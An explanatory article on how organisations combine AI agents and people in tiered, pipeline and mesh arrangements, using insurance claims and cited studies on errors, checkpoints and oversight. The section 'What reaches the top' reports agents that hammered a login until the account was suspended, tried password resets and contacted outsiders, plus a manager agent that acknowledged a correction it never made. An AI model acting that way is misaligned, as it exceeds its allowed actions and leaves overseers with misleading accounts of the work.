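# Tiered command or flat pipeline: how to combine people and AI agents, find failures and avoid over-trust

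## The arrangements and where people fit in them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work towards a goal over several steps. On an insurance claim for storm damage, an agent can open the policy file, look up the weather on the day and enter an amount in the payment system, while a chatbot only answers questions about the claim. Organisations now put several agents on the same piece of work, alongside employees who do part of it or are responsible for it. They then have to decide who assigns the work, who receives the results and where a person steps in. They can put one agent or person in charge of the rest. They can also have nobody in charge, and either move the work through a fixed sequence of stages or let the agents and people pass it among themselves.

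An agent works in a loop, which *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes formally. At step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t$ of its actions and their results. The model uses that history to pick an action, $\alpha_t = \pi(h_t)$. The outside world returns a result, $o_t = E(\alpha_t)$, and the system adds both to the history, so that $h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t)$. If the agent misreads a date at step two, the error is normally still in the history at step nine, and the choices in between may depend on it.

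Teams of such agents can be large. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) collects public figures up to May 2026. In these, the Chinese developer Moonshot reports up to 300 agents and 4,000 coordinated steps for its Kimi K2.6 system, and Anthropic describes sixteen copies of its Claude model building a C compiler together. Settling an insurance claim takes far fewer agents, and a claims department is a convenient example because its steps are easy to name.

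### One claims process, three arrangements

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims to settle. Each claim needs four steps: read the documents, check the cover, assess the loss and approve payment. An AI agent or a person can do any step.

In tiered command, an orchestrator splits the task, assigns the parts to workers, checks the results and combines them. For a flooded kitchen, the orchestrator sends the file to the reading worker and gets back a date, a policy number and some invoices. The orchestrator checks these, sends the policy number and the cause of the damage to the cover worker, and continues until the worker who approves payments has a complete case. The workers never deal with one another. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Building effective agents*, defines this arrangement by the orchestrator's ability to work out the subtasks from each input, so nobody has to list them beforehand.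 A claim with an invoice in Portuguese, for example, gets a translation step that the other claims do not. A worker can also be an orchestrator, which adds another tier. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, lists this as a separate type. The loss assessor, for instance, might have one agent pricing the floor and another pricing the appliances.

A pipeline is a fixed sequence of stations, each working on the output of the one before. The reading station turns the claim file into a short structured record, the cover station adds a yes or no, the loss station adds an amount, and the last station approves or refuses the claim. The developer sets the order in advance and the agents can't change it, which Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns* treats as the defining feature of a pipeline. Anthropic would call this a "workflow" and keep the word "agent" for systems in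 which the model directs its own process, though a single station can contain an agent in that sense. Each station works only from what reaches it. *SARC* points out that agents in the middle of a pipeline may not have the full intent of the person who set the task. Here, the loss station may never receive the customer's letter, only the figures that the reading station took from it.

In a mesh, agents or people pass work directly to one another and no one is in charge of the whole. The cover agent returns a claim to the reading agent because the policy number makes no sense. The loss agent notices that the damaged shed stands on a neighbour's land and sends the claim back to cover. Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) describes how developers build a mesh by declaring which agent may pass work to which. Each permitted transfer appears to the agent as one more tool,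 with a line of text describing when to use it. In the Python version, if the developer declares no transfers, every agent can pass work to every other.

"Mesh" also refers to a second design, which is often the one tested in experiments. In Kim and colleagues' "decentralized" system, all the agents work on the same task at once, exchange messages in rounds of debate and settle on a consensus. In Microsoft's version, only one agent holds the case at a time. The two run so differently that a result about one may not apply to the other. Kim and colleagues compare five arrangements, none of which is a pipeline: a single agent, independent agents whose outputs the system joins together, centralised, decentralised and hybrid.

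The arrangements differ in their number of links. With $n$ workers, tiered command has $n$ links, one from the orchestrator to each worker, a pipeline has $n-1$, and a mesh in which everyone can reach everyone has $n(n-1)/2$. For the four claims steps, that makes 4, 3 and 6 links, a difference that hardly matters. For twenty workers, it makes 20, 19 and 190.

These arrangements can be hard to tell apart in real systems. An orchestrator that runs its workers in strict order, for example, looks like a pipeline from outside. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) handles this by separating who is connected to whom from the order in which information flows. A practical test is where a result goes when a step finishes. In tiered command it goes back up, in a pipeline it goes to the next station, and in a mesh it goes wherever the worker sends it.

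By that test, the insurer Allianz runs a mixture. Its *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes Project Nemo, which it launched in Australia in July 2025 for claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. The system has seven agents, including a planner that starts the work and a cyber agent that monitors data security. Other agents check the cover, the weather on the day, signs of fraud and the amount due. The payout agent reports its figure to the planner, as a worker would to an orchestrator. An audit agent then writes up all the decisions for an employee, who decides on the payment. The steps before the employee's review take less than five minutes.

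### Handoffs, checkpoints and traces

All three arrangements depend on handoffs. A handoff is the passing of work, with some of its context, from one agent or person to another. Microsoft's guide lists three options for what the next agent receives: the full raw record, a summary of it, or only a new instruction. The full record soon gets long, while a summary can leave out a detail the loss assessor needs. In Microsoft's handoff software, all agents share one transcript, so each can see what the earlier ones wrote. A bare pipeline passes on only what the previous station produced.

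A checkpoint is a point where work stops until a person or an automatic check lets it through. Some checkpoints sit at a fixed place, such as one where every claim stops before payment. Others are attached to an action. Microsoft's Agent Framework, for example, lets developers mark certain tools so that work pauses for a person's approval whenever an agent tries to use them. Others depend on an agent asking for help. Microsoft's handoff tour recommends the fixed pause when a person should always inspect the result, and the handoff when the agent should judge whether a person needs to be involved. With the handoff, a claim that the agent wrongly judges to be simple never reaches a person.

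The trace is the record of what each agent or person received, did and produced during a task. Zhang treats it as a graph of events over time: an orchestrator starts a worker, delegates, messages pass, a tool runs, a result returns, somebody combines the results, and the work stops. In tiered command most of these events involve the orchestrator, so its record covers most of the task. In a mesh no single participant has such a record, so Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, judge peer arrangements harder to audit. To address this, *SARC* proposes a "virtual orchestrator" that assigns no work but holds the rules. Agents must consult it before any action that crosses from one agent to another.

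### Where the people sit

*Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) distinguishes the orchestrator, who directs a process, from the workers who carry out each activity in it. A person, a system of fixed rules or an agent can fill either role. A detective who runs an investigation and leaves the digital evidence to an agent is a human orchestrator with an artificial worker. The reverse also occurs, when an agent directs the process and assigns a step to an employee.

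For the claims department, this leaves three places that a person can occupy. They look different in each arrangement.

| | Sets the goal and approves the plan | Does one of the steps | Handles the cases the agents send up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered command | Reads the orchestrator's plan before the work starts, and can change it | Takes an assignment, such as assessing storm-damaged roofs, and reports back to the orchestrator | Gets the claims that the orchestrator could not settle, with the workers' results attached |
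| Pipeline | Approves the order of the stations and the rules at each, once, before the first claim arrives | Sits at a station and sees every claim that reaches it, for instance to approve payment | Gets the claims that fail a test between two stations |
| Mesh | Approves the list of permitted handoffs and the limits on each agent, since there is no plan to read | Is one more member, to whom agents pass claims and who passes them on | Gets a claim from whichever agent holds it when the agents can take it no further |

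Approving the plan matters most under tiered command, because each request gets a new plan. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes the usual form of tiered command. A central planner breaks the request into a chart of subtasks that shows which must finish before others can start, and the workers begin only once the chart is complete. A person can read the chart and remove a step before any work begins. People approve the steps of a pipeline when they design it, which may be months before a given request.

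A person assigned to one step may do the work or check an agent's work. In an example from Dumas and colleagues, an agent at a private bank prepares investment recommendations, and an executive must approve each one before anyone acts on it. The claims employee in Nemo has the same role, and Allianz states that payout decisions in Nemo are never automated. Because a person decides every claim, each one takes some human attention.

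Handling only the cases sent up takes far less of that attention. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that in 2025 the company's German pet insurance processed 49.7% of claims with no person involved. Claims the system is uncertain about go to a human expert. The same company has a person decide every payment in another process. Systems usually sort cases by a confidence cutoff, and those that score below it go to a person or a stronger model.

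The balance among the three places shifts as agents take on larger pieces of work. In a 2026 essay on software engineers, Microsoft distinguishes four roles by the smallest unit of work the human approves: an author accepts or rejects single lines of code, an editor reviews a complete feature, a director sets the goal and judges the finished task, and an orchestrator runs many agents at once and reviews the exceptions. Microsoft warns against treating the roles as a progression. Work belongs in the last two roles only if it has a clear specification and a measurable standard of quality. A claims department has both for only some claims.

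### What four steps at 95% add up to

Suppose now that each of the four steps is right 95% of the time. That sounds respectable. Of 1,000 claims, 950 come out of the reading step correct, about 902 are still correct after the cover check, about 857 after the loss assessment and about 815 after approval:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.95^4 \approx 815$$

The other 185 claims go wrong at some step, so the insurer pays a claim it should have refused, refuses one it should have paid, or pays the wrong amount. For 950 claims to come out right, each step would have to be correct about 98.7% of the time. A person who handles one of the steps has their own error rate, which affects the final result in the same way as an agent's.

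This result depends on two assumptions. One is that errors are independent, so a claim that the reading step got right is as likely as any other to go wrong at the cover check. Without independence, 950 claims come out right if the same 50 illegible files cause all four steps to fail, but only 800 do if each step fails on a different 50.

The other assumption is that a wrong claim stays wrong because nobody corrects it. This can be false in all three arrangements. An orchestrator can reject a worker's result, and a member of a mesh can send a claim back. A pipeline can't send a claim back unless the developer builds a way to do so, but it can have a test between stations that stops a bad record. A checker who is sometimes mistaken will also spoil some claims that were right.

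While both assumptions hold, the four steps leave 815 claims under tiered command, pipeline and mesh alike. If anything, tiered command does worse, because the orchestrator can also fail. If each claim also depends on the orchestrator being right, and it is right 95% of the time, the product gains a fifth factor and about 774 claims survive. One arrangement can therefore outperform another only by changing the error rates, the correlation between errors or the way errors are corrected.

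That gives four questions to ask about each arrangement. How many of the 185 wrong claims does it stop before the insurer pays, and does it ever turn one mistake into many? When a customer complains about a wrong payment, can the insurer find the step that caused it, whether there are four steps or forty? If the staff have time to check 100 claims, does the confidence cutoff select them from the 185 wrong ones, or mostly from the 815 that were fine? And when an employee receives a claim with an agent's recommendation, do they check it as carefully as the agent's error rate calls for, or do they over-trust the agent and approve it?

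## The case for tiered command

In the claims example, 185 of 1,000 claims go wrong because nobody catches the mistakes. Tiered command gives that job to the orchestrator, which receives every result and can check it before anyone builds on it. If the reading worker reports a policy that ran out in March and the cover worker approves damage from June, the orchestrator has both results and can send one back.

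People who favour tiered command also like having the plan in one place. After forty handoffs in a mesh, there may be no agent that has a record of which steps are still open. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for mathematical research, keeps a "task ledger" outside the agents' conversation. Each item has an identifier, a description, an owner and a status, and software checks that the fields are complete. The ledger is meant to solve two problems. Models lose track of the state of the work in long conversations, and their progress reports can be too vague to show that no progress has been made.

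Tiered command appeals to the person in charge because they can deal with a single agent, the orchestrator. A claims manager who wants to know why a claim for a flooded kitchen is still unpaid asks the orchestrator instead of four agents. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) describes this person as "on the loop", meaning that they set the goals and oversee the work while an agent handles the moment-to-moment decisions. When a person is "in the loop", most critical decisions wait for them. Responsibility should also be clearer under tiered command, because the orchestrator makes every assignment and the record shows who had which task.

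### The orchestrator's loop

An orchestrator may also have to change its plan partway through a task. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system that uses two nested loops to allow this. Its orchestrator directs four workers: one operates a web browser, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it.

In the outer loop, the orchestrator makes the plan. It first lists the facts it has, the facts to look up, the facts to work out, and its educated guesses. Keeping the guesses separate makes it less likely that an agent will treat one as fact. The orchestrator then reads a short description of each worker and writes a list of steps, assigning each one to a worker. Neither the orchestrator nor the workers have to follow the plan exactly.

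The inner loop assigns and inspects. Before each move the orchestrator answers five questions:

- Is the request fully satisfied?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which worker should act next?
- What instruction should that worker get?

The chosen worker carries out the instruction and reports back, and the orchestrator goes through the questions again. Whenever it finds repetition or a lack of progress, it adds one to a counter. Once the counter passes two, it leaves the inner loop, considers what went wrong and what it has learned, and rewrites the plan. All the workers then clear their memories. This erases a date that a worker misread on the first attempt, unless the orchestrator has copied it into its list of facts.

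When the orchestrator judges the task complete, or time runs out, it reviews the transcript and gives an answer or its best guess.

To test how much the written plan and progress checks matter, Fourney and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose who acted next. Performance on GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants, fell by 31%. This is evidence that planning and tracking help, but it doesn't show whether a team needs someone in charge, because the simpler version was still an orchestrator.

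The five questions are mostly about progress. Only the first is close to a check on whether the work is right, and an orchestrator can answer it too soon. When Fourney and colleagues had a model sort the system's failures by cause, the second most common cause was marking a task as complete without enough verification. An orchestrator is well placed to check results, but the developer has to make it do so.

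Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the same loop for a different job, answering research questions by searching the web and company documents. A lead agent works out a strategy and saves it to memory, because the system cuts off any conversation longer than 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It then starts three to five subagents, which search at the same time and report their findings. If the lead agent decides the findings aren't enough, it starts more subagents or changes the strategy. At the end, a separate agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

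Many of the early problems came from bad assignments by the lead agent, which would give instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic found that each subagent needs an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The lead agent also needed rules about effort, since early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. It now uses one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact, and two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison.

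Anthropic's system, with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 workers, beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent searched one query at a time and failed. Anthropic thinks such teams work mainly because they use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain therefore partly reflects a much larger token budget, and a mesh with the same budget might have gained as much.

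### Tokens and waiting

Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. If tokens cost the same, the multi-agent system costs nearly four times as much as the single agent. A later Anthropic guide, *Building multi-agent systems* (2026), puts the figure at 3 to 10 times the tokens of a single agent on equivalent tasks, according to Coleman's *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (2026). The extra tokens go to context that several agents each have to read, coordination messages and handoff summaries. Magentic-One needed dozens of model calls for most problems, which in 2024 could mean several dollars and tens of minutes per task. An insurer might accept that cost and delay for a disputed house fire claim, but not for a claim over a freezer of spoiled food.

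Tiered command can speed up work or slow it down. Parallel searching cut Anthropic's research time by up to 90% on complex queries. But the lead agent waits for a set of subagents to finish before it continues, so one slow search can hold up the whole system. During that wait, the lead agent can't redirect a subagent that has gone off course, and the subagents can't warn one another.

This waiting can hurt a team more than the orchestrator helps it. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave teams of ten agents 12 hours to work on technical problems. In the flat teams, all agents could post and read notes on a shared forum. In the managed teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and collected the reports, and the workers had no direct contact with each other. On three tasks, the managed teams did worse than both the flat teams and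 the same number of agents working alone. On one of these tasks, a groundwater problem, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4 out of 100, while the average flat team scored 76.5. Wang and colleagues blame the orchestrator, since workers waited for it and could share findings only through it.

Unlike insurance claims, though, these tasks came with a program that scored every attempt, which is unusual. Any agent could call it, so the workers could find out for themselves whether an idea was good and had little need for an orchestrator to inspect it.

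### A supervisor on 10,000 filings

Reading financial filings is closer to claims work. Kulkarni and Kulkarni (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing*, compared four arrangements of agents on 10,000 company reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The agents had to extract 25 items from each report, such as revenue, board size and the chief executive's salary. Annotators with accounting or financial analysis credentials helped establish the right answers.

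In the supervised arrangement, workers give each extracted value a confidence score. If the score is below 0.85, the supervisor assigns the item again, at most twice, possibly to another worker or a different model. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate of five models. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the system extracts wrong values or misses right ones.

| Arrangement | F1 | Filings with all 25 items right | Median time | Cost per filing |
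|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.903 | 64.8% | 38.7 s | $0.187 |
| Parallel workers whose results one agent merges | 0.914 | 67.2% | 21.3 s | $0.221 |
| Supervisor and workers | 0.929 | 71.8% | 46.2 s | $0.261 |
| Correction loop | 0.943 | 75.8% | 74.1 s | $0.430 |

The supervisor gets 70 more filings in every 1,000 completely right than the pipeline does, and it costs 40% more. All five models are now old, so the differences between rows are more informative than the absolute figures.

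Most of the supervisor's advantage comes from second attempts at doubtful items. When Kulkarni and Kulkarni switched these off, F1 fell from 0.929 to 0.908, barely above the pipeline and below the parallel workers. Having a supervisor divide up the work added about 0.005, and the second attempts added 0.021. They didn't test a pipeline that repeats its doubtful items, which might close much of the gap.

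The correction loop, which has no supervisor, supports the same conclusion. A checking agent tests whether dates and amounts have the right format, whether the balance sheet adds up and whether the filing supports each value. Anything that fails goes to a correcting agent, up to three times. The loop was the most accurate of the four arrangements, so an organisation can have its results checked without putting anyone in command. Checking with a supervisor costs 61% as much as the loop, because the supervisor repeats only the items that look doubtful.

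Kulkarni and Kulkarni also built a cheaper version of the supervised system, which reuses earlier answers and sends easy items to a cheap model. It reached an F1 of 0.924 at $0.148 per filing. They say it keeps 89% of the correction loop's gain at 1.15 times the pipeline's cost, but by their own figures it keeps about half the gain at 0.79 times the cost. It is still cheaper and more accurate than the pipeline, but the pipeline used none of these cost-saving methods and could have used at least some of them.

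Supervision also changes the kinds of mistakes a system makes. Kulkarni and Kulkarni examined 125 errors from each arrangement. Failures to connect figures in different tables made up 28.4% of the pipeline's errors and 14.3% of the supervised system's. Conflicts, deadlocks and corrupted messages between agents made up 12.4% of the supervised system's errors and none of the pipeline's. The supervised system's lead shrank under load. At 100,000 filings a day on the same machines, its F1 was 0.891, against 0.886 for the pipeline and 0.898 for the parallel workers.

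### An AI manager with people as workers

The workers in these experiments are all AI agents, but Masters and colleagues propose a "Manager Agent" that also assigns work to people. Its plan is a task graph, the kind of chart a central planner draws up under tiered command. For a storm claim, the graph would put "check the cover" before "inspect the roof", and the manager might give the first task to an agent and the second to a human assessor.

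The manager sees the graph, information about the workers and other resources, and the messages. It may not directly see the documents that the workers produce, their detailed logs or the client's real priorities. A worker may see only its own tasks, messages and output. Masters and colleagues model the whole as a partially observable stochastic game, a mathematical description of several decision-makers, each with their own actions, incomplete view and reward. Because the rewards are separate, the model can represent an assessor who closes inspections quickly to meet speed targets, even if the claims then come back.

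At each turn the manager picks from a list of actions. It can open a task to see its status and output, or check who is free. It can also add, remove, split, reorder or assign tasks, send a message, do nothing, or ask to end the work. Opening a task uses up a turn, so a manager with limited turns has to choose which results to look at.

Masters and colleagues tested managers based on GPT-5 in the MA-Gym simulator on 20 workflows, including a bank licence application, a product recall and a contract negotiation. Workers could join or leave partway through, and the client's priorities could shift, typically from speed to quality and then to compliance. The human workers were simulated. Each manager had at most 100 actions and ran every workflow five times.

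One manager reasoned about the state of the work before each action. Another assigned every task at the start to whichever worker looked most suitable. A third, the baseline, took actions that the simulator picked at random. The goal score below measures how much of the required output the team delivered, judged largely by a language model. The constraint score measures how well the team kept to the rules, and drops to zero if the team breaks a strict one.

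| Manager | Goal score (0 to 1) | Constraint score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons before each action | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Assigns everything at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |
| Random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |

The manager that ran the full loop, with inspection and replanning, delivered much less than the one that handed out the work and left it alone. It was also slow, averaging 46.9 simulated hours per workflow, largely because tasks waited for people to finish earlier ones. Assigning everything at once was faster in 16 of the 20 workflows.

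In return, the step-by-step manager followed the rules better, especially in workflows heavy on documents and audits, where it scored 0.579 against 0.419. An insurer might accept slower claims in exchange for better compliance. But random actions score 0.432 on constraints, so the 0.589 is less impressive than it looks.

In the same test, the stronger model, GPT-5, planned more than GPT-4.1 (it split tasks 217 times versus 15) and sent fewer messages (213 versus 509). It also achieved more of the goals, though it rarely scored above 0.6 to 0.7 on any workflow. The two models followed the rules about equally well.

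*ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve newer models as managers, giving each the same AI workers and 258 rounds of work in law, medicine, business and other fields. The manager could read only text and open only some of the folders, so it had to delegate. New or corrected files arrived before 44 of the rounds, and a program checked the results. Claude Fable 5 did best, getting 74.4% of the rounds right. GPT-5.5 got 63.6%, and the weakest model got 34.5%. Almost no model got every round of a scenario right, so even the good managers tended to make a mistake somewhere in a longer job.

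The managers were worst at deciding what each worker should be allowed to see. For every model, workers opened on average less than half of the files the manager had given them access to. In claims handling, this would be like giving a roof assessor the customer's medical records along with the photographs. The extra access didn't help the managers complete more rounds, and it increases the damage a faulty worker can do.

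The two tests use different tasks and scores, so 74.4% is not evidence of an improvement on 0.313. Because one test simulates its human workers and the other has none, neither can show how employees respond when an agent assigns them work, or whether they tell the agent when an assignment makes no sense.

### What reaches the top

Workers save the orchestrator from reading everything, so it usually has to judge their work from summaries. The subagents in Anthropic's research system condense their findings for the lead agent. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains that a subagent in the company's programming tool works in a separate context and returns only its result. *AgentX* (2025), which ran several systems, notes that Magentic-One's agents pass on their reflections on a tool's output, not their whole context.

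Suppose the loss worker reports "kitchen floor, 4,200 dollars, invoice attached", and the invoice is dated a week before the flood. The worker didn't notice the date, so it isn't in the report, and the orchestrator has no reason to check it. The supervisor in the filings experiment has the same weakness. It sends back only the values that a worker is unsure of, so a wrong value with a confidence of 0.95 goes through.

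Defenders of the design can reply that summaries make large tasks possible, since the combined records of ten workers might not fit in one agent's context. Separate contexts also let each worker follow its own line of enquiry, and the orchestrator can open the underlying work, as the Manager Agent does when it inspects a task. This is a good answer when results look odd, but the orchestrator also needs a standing instruction to compare results that look fine with the source, like the correction loop's rule that every value must have support in the filing.

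A person at the top is one step further away and reads a summary of summaries. In one case Xiong and colleagues describe, the manager acknowledged in conversation a correction to a product launch but never put it into the finished document. Anyone who followed only the conversation would have thought the correction had been made.

Fourney and colleagues saw more worrying behaviour while they were developing Magentic-One. Agents that couldn't log in to a test website kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then tried to reset its password. In a handful of cases, agents tried to get help from people outside the system, including one that drafted a freedom of information request to a government body. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, or because human observers stopped them. The researchers were monitoring the logs closely, but a user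 who saw only the final answer would not have known about any of this.

To deal with this, Masters and colleagues would keep the manager's messages and actions as a permanent audit trail. They also want to protect workers from becoming a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human who gets blamed when a system fails. A roof assessor who went to the wrong house could use the trail to show that the manager had supplied the address. But the trail helps only if somebody reads it, and the claims manager saves time with a single counterpart by not reading the rest. One compromise is to read a few randomly chosen files in full. If the 185 wrong claims were still among the day's 1,000, a sample of 20 would contain three or four of them on average.

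## The case for flat pipelines and meshes

Under tiered command, one worker's findings can reach another only through the orchestrator. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a code review team. An agent looking for security holes finds a flaw in how users log in, which also matters to the agent assessing the program's overall design. The orchestrator has to notice the connection and forward the finding, and after several such transfers critical details often disappear. People who favour flat arrangements want workers to pass findings to each other directly.

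A pipeline sets the route for each case in advance. Each station has a defined input and output, so a developer can test one station alone, and a manager knows where every case goes next. Dumas and colleagues describe a pipeline for drafting contracts: one agent picks a template, the next adapts the clauses, another checks compliance and the last assesses the risk. Because the order is fixed, the company can put a lawyer at the compliance station and nowhere else. A station can also sort cases by who should handle them. In customer service, agents could answer simple questions, fixed rules could settle billing disputes, and people could take sensitive complaints.

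In a mesh, whoever has the relevant knowledge can act on it straight away. Microsoft's tour of handoffs describes an online shop with separate agents for orders and returns. If a customer who is returning a kettle decides they want a replacement, the returns agent can pass the conversation directly to the orders agent. Going back through the front-desk agent would take an extra turn and could lose context. People can work this way too. A roof assessor who sees signs of arson can call the fraud investigator without waiting for a manager to read a report.

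Anthropic still recommends starting with an orchestrator for most uses, because it handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination overhead. The case for flat arrangements therefore depends on what information their handoffs preserve and how much overhead they add.

### What one handoff carries

For example, a customer might claim for water damage under a policy that covers burst pipes but not slow leaks, and mention in a letter that the pipe had been dripping since January. In a pipeline, the reading station turns the file into a record with a policy number, a date in June, the cause "water from pipe" and three invoices. The record has no field for the drip, so the cover station approves the claim without that information.

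The developer can prevent this. In Microsoft's pipeline software, each agent by default receives the previous agent's full conversation, including that agent's own input, so the next agent would also receive the letter. The developer can instead pass on only the previous agent's response, which is shorter and takes less compute to process but leaves out the letter.

A short, fixed record does have the advantage that a program can check it. The pipeline can stop a claim if the policy number field is empty, but that kind of check won't find the drip.

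Each station is responsible for the claim only while working on it. The reading station, for example, has no further role once it has passed on its record. Unless the insurer names somebody, nobody is responsible for the claim all the way from the first letter to the payment.

Now suppose the agents form a mesh. The loss agent looks up the plumber's report, reads about the slow leak and transfers the claim to the cover agent. In Microsoft's handoff software, the shared transcript leaves out the results of tool calls, so the cover agent gets the loss agent's message without the plumber's report. If the message is only "please check the cover again", the cover agent has to rediscover the leak. OpenAI's software for building agents passes on the entire conversation history by default, but the developer can filter parts of it out.

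In Microsoft's software, an agent that receives a transferred task takes full ownership of it. An agent can instead call a specialist as a tool, get the answer back and keep the task. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends this when the main agent should stay responsible for the final answer. This arrangement is a small tiered command, and a mesh can contain several.

### How the links add up

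In a full mesh, every member is linked to every other, so $n$ members have $n(n-1)/2$ links. Ten members have 45 links, and twenty have 190. Somebody has to describe each link, test it and decide what may pass along it. In Microsoft's software, each transfer tool works in one direction, so a full mesh of twenty agents needs 380 of them, and each agent has 19 to choose from.

Developers can forbid most of these transfers. In one of Microsoft's examples, only the returns agent may pass a customer to the refund agent. Such limits shorten the list of tools, but the software still sends every message to every agent. With twenty agents, each message goes to nineteen others, most of which may not need it.

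### Red Hat's ticket pipeline

The software company Red Hat describes a pipeline for sorting a backlog of tickets, the bug reports and requests that developers keep in a tracking system called Jira. Each ticket moves across a board with five zones:

- In Discover, an agent regularly looks for new tickets, works out which code repository each one concerns, and places it in Triage.
- In Triage, a separate agent session for each ticket asks whether it names a repository, has concrete requirements and makes clear when the work is done. Complete tickets go to Ready and the rest go to Blocked.
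- Blocked holds the tickets that need more information.
- In Enrich, an agent adds test results, open code changes and related issues, writes a summary and updates the ticket in Jira. If that is enough, the ticket goes to Ready. Otherwise it returns to Blocked for a person to deal with.
- In Ready, a person reviews the ticket or another agent takes it further.

People therefore sit in two places. They supply what the agents couldn't find, and they review tickets at the end.

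The summaries always have the same fields and headings, so the next agent or person knows where to look. Red Hat would define this format first if it started again. The agents keep no memory between sessions, so each one works out what to do next from the ticket's position on the board and the notes attached to it.

Red Hat's first version was a single agent with one long set of instructions. An error on one ticket made the whole batch fail. After Red Hat split the work, an error on one ticket made only that ticket fail. Red Hat also found that quality rose each time it narrowed an agent's job.

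The pipeline handles dozens of tickets a week and has cut sorting time from hours to minutes. Red Hat gives no error rate, so it is unclear how many tickets reach Ready with errors. The Triage questions check whether the information is there, so a ticket that names the wrong repository could pass. Because the Enrich agent writes its results back into Jira, its mistakes can also end up in the record everybody else relies on.

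### Going back a step

A common objection to pipelines is that a fixed order leaves no way to revise an earlier step. In an example from Microsoft's tour, a researcher, a writer and an editor work in sequence, so if the writer needs another source, it cannot ask the researcher for one.

The usual reply is to add a return loop, which the developer can build in two ways. A rule can send a draft back whenever the writer marks it as short of sources. This is predictable, but the writer's output has to be in a form the rule can read. Alternatively, the developer can give the writer a tool for transferring work to the researcher and let the writer decide when to use it. This needs less code, but the writer may not notice that anything is missing.

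In the claims example, the reading station gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong. Suppose the cover station spots half of these and returns them, and the second reading is right 95% of the time. That repairs about 24 claims. If the loop does no harm to the other claims, all four steps are correct for about 835 claims instead of 815. But if the 25 returned files are illegible, the second reading will probably fail too. A loop needs to add something new, such as a better scan or a person. In Red Hat's loop, Enrich first adds information, and the remaining tickets then go to people.

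Loops also add links. If each of four stations can return a claim to any earlier one, there are six return routes, as many as the links in a full mesh of four. A pipeline keeps most of its simplicity if it has only a few loops, placed where errors tend to be found.

### A fixed order against a coordinator

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested whether agents do better in a fixed order or under a coordinating agent. In the fixed order, each agent saw the finished work of all the agents before it, then chose its own role or sat the task out. In the second arrangement, the coordinator assigned roles at the start and the other agents worked in parallel. Two further arrangements had neither a coordinator nor a fixed order. In one, the agents announced their intended roles before deciding. In the other, they all chose at once with only a record of roles from earlier tasks.

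With eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, the fixed order scored 0.724 for quality on a scale from 0.25 to 1. The coordinator scored 0.640, and the other two arrangements scored 0.510 and 0.503. With sixteen agents on tasks whose phases depend on one another, the fixed order beat the coordinator by 12 to 14% on each of three newer models.

Dochkina's explanation is that finished work is better information than a plan or a statement of intent. An agent that can see a completed security review won't write another one, whereas agents that all choose their roles at the same time often duplicate them. A coordinator has to divide the task before anyone has learned from working on it.

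This is good evidence for letting agents see earlier work, but weaker evidence against tiered command. Dochkina's coordinator only assigned roles and never inspected a result or sent one back, whereas second attempts produced most of the supervisor's advantage in the filings experiment by Kulkarni and Kulkarni. The winning arrangement was also unlike most pipelines, since its members saw everything and picked their own jobs. The tasks were synthetic, and a language model graded the results. A practical drawback is that the sixteenth agent has to wait for the other fifteen.

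Letting agents choose their own roles doesn't suit every model. In a separate comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher with chosen roles than with fixed ones (0.594 against 0.574), but GLM-5, a weaker model, scored lower (0.519 against 0.574). An organisation that uses cheap models may do better with narrow, predefined stations like Red Hat's.

### The cost of moving context

Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, offers a theory of why arrangements differ. Economists have long asked when one way of coordinating work costs more than another, counting expenses such as bargaining and monitoring. Liu argues that for agents the main expense is often context. "Contextual transaction cost" is the cost of making the context of a task usable when it moves between agents, or between agents and their tools, their memory or the people who review their work. For a single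 event $e$, such as one handoff, it is a weighted sum of six burdens:

$$CTC_e = \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k \, b_{k,e}$$

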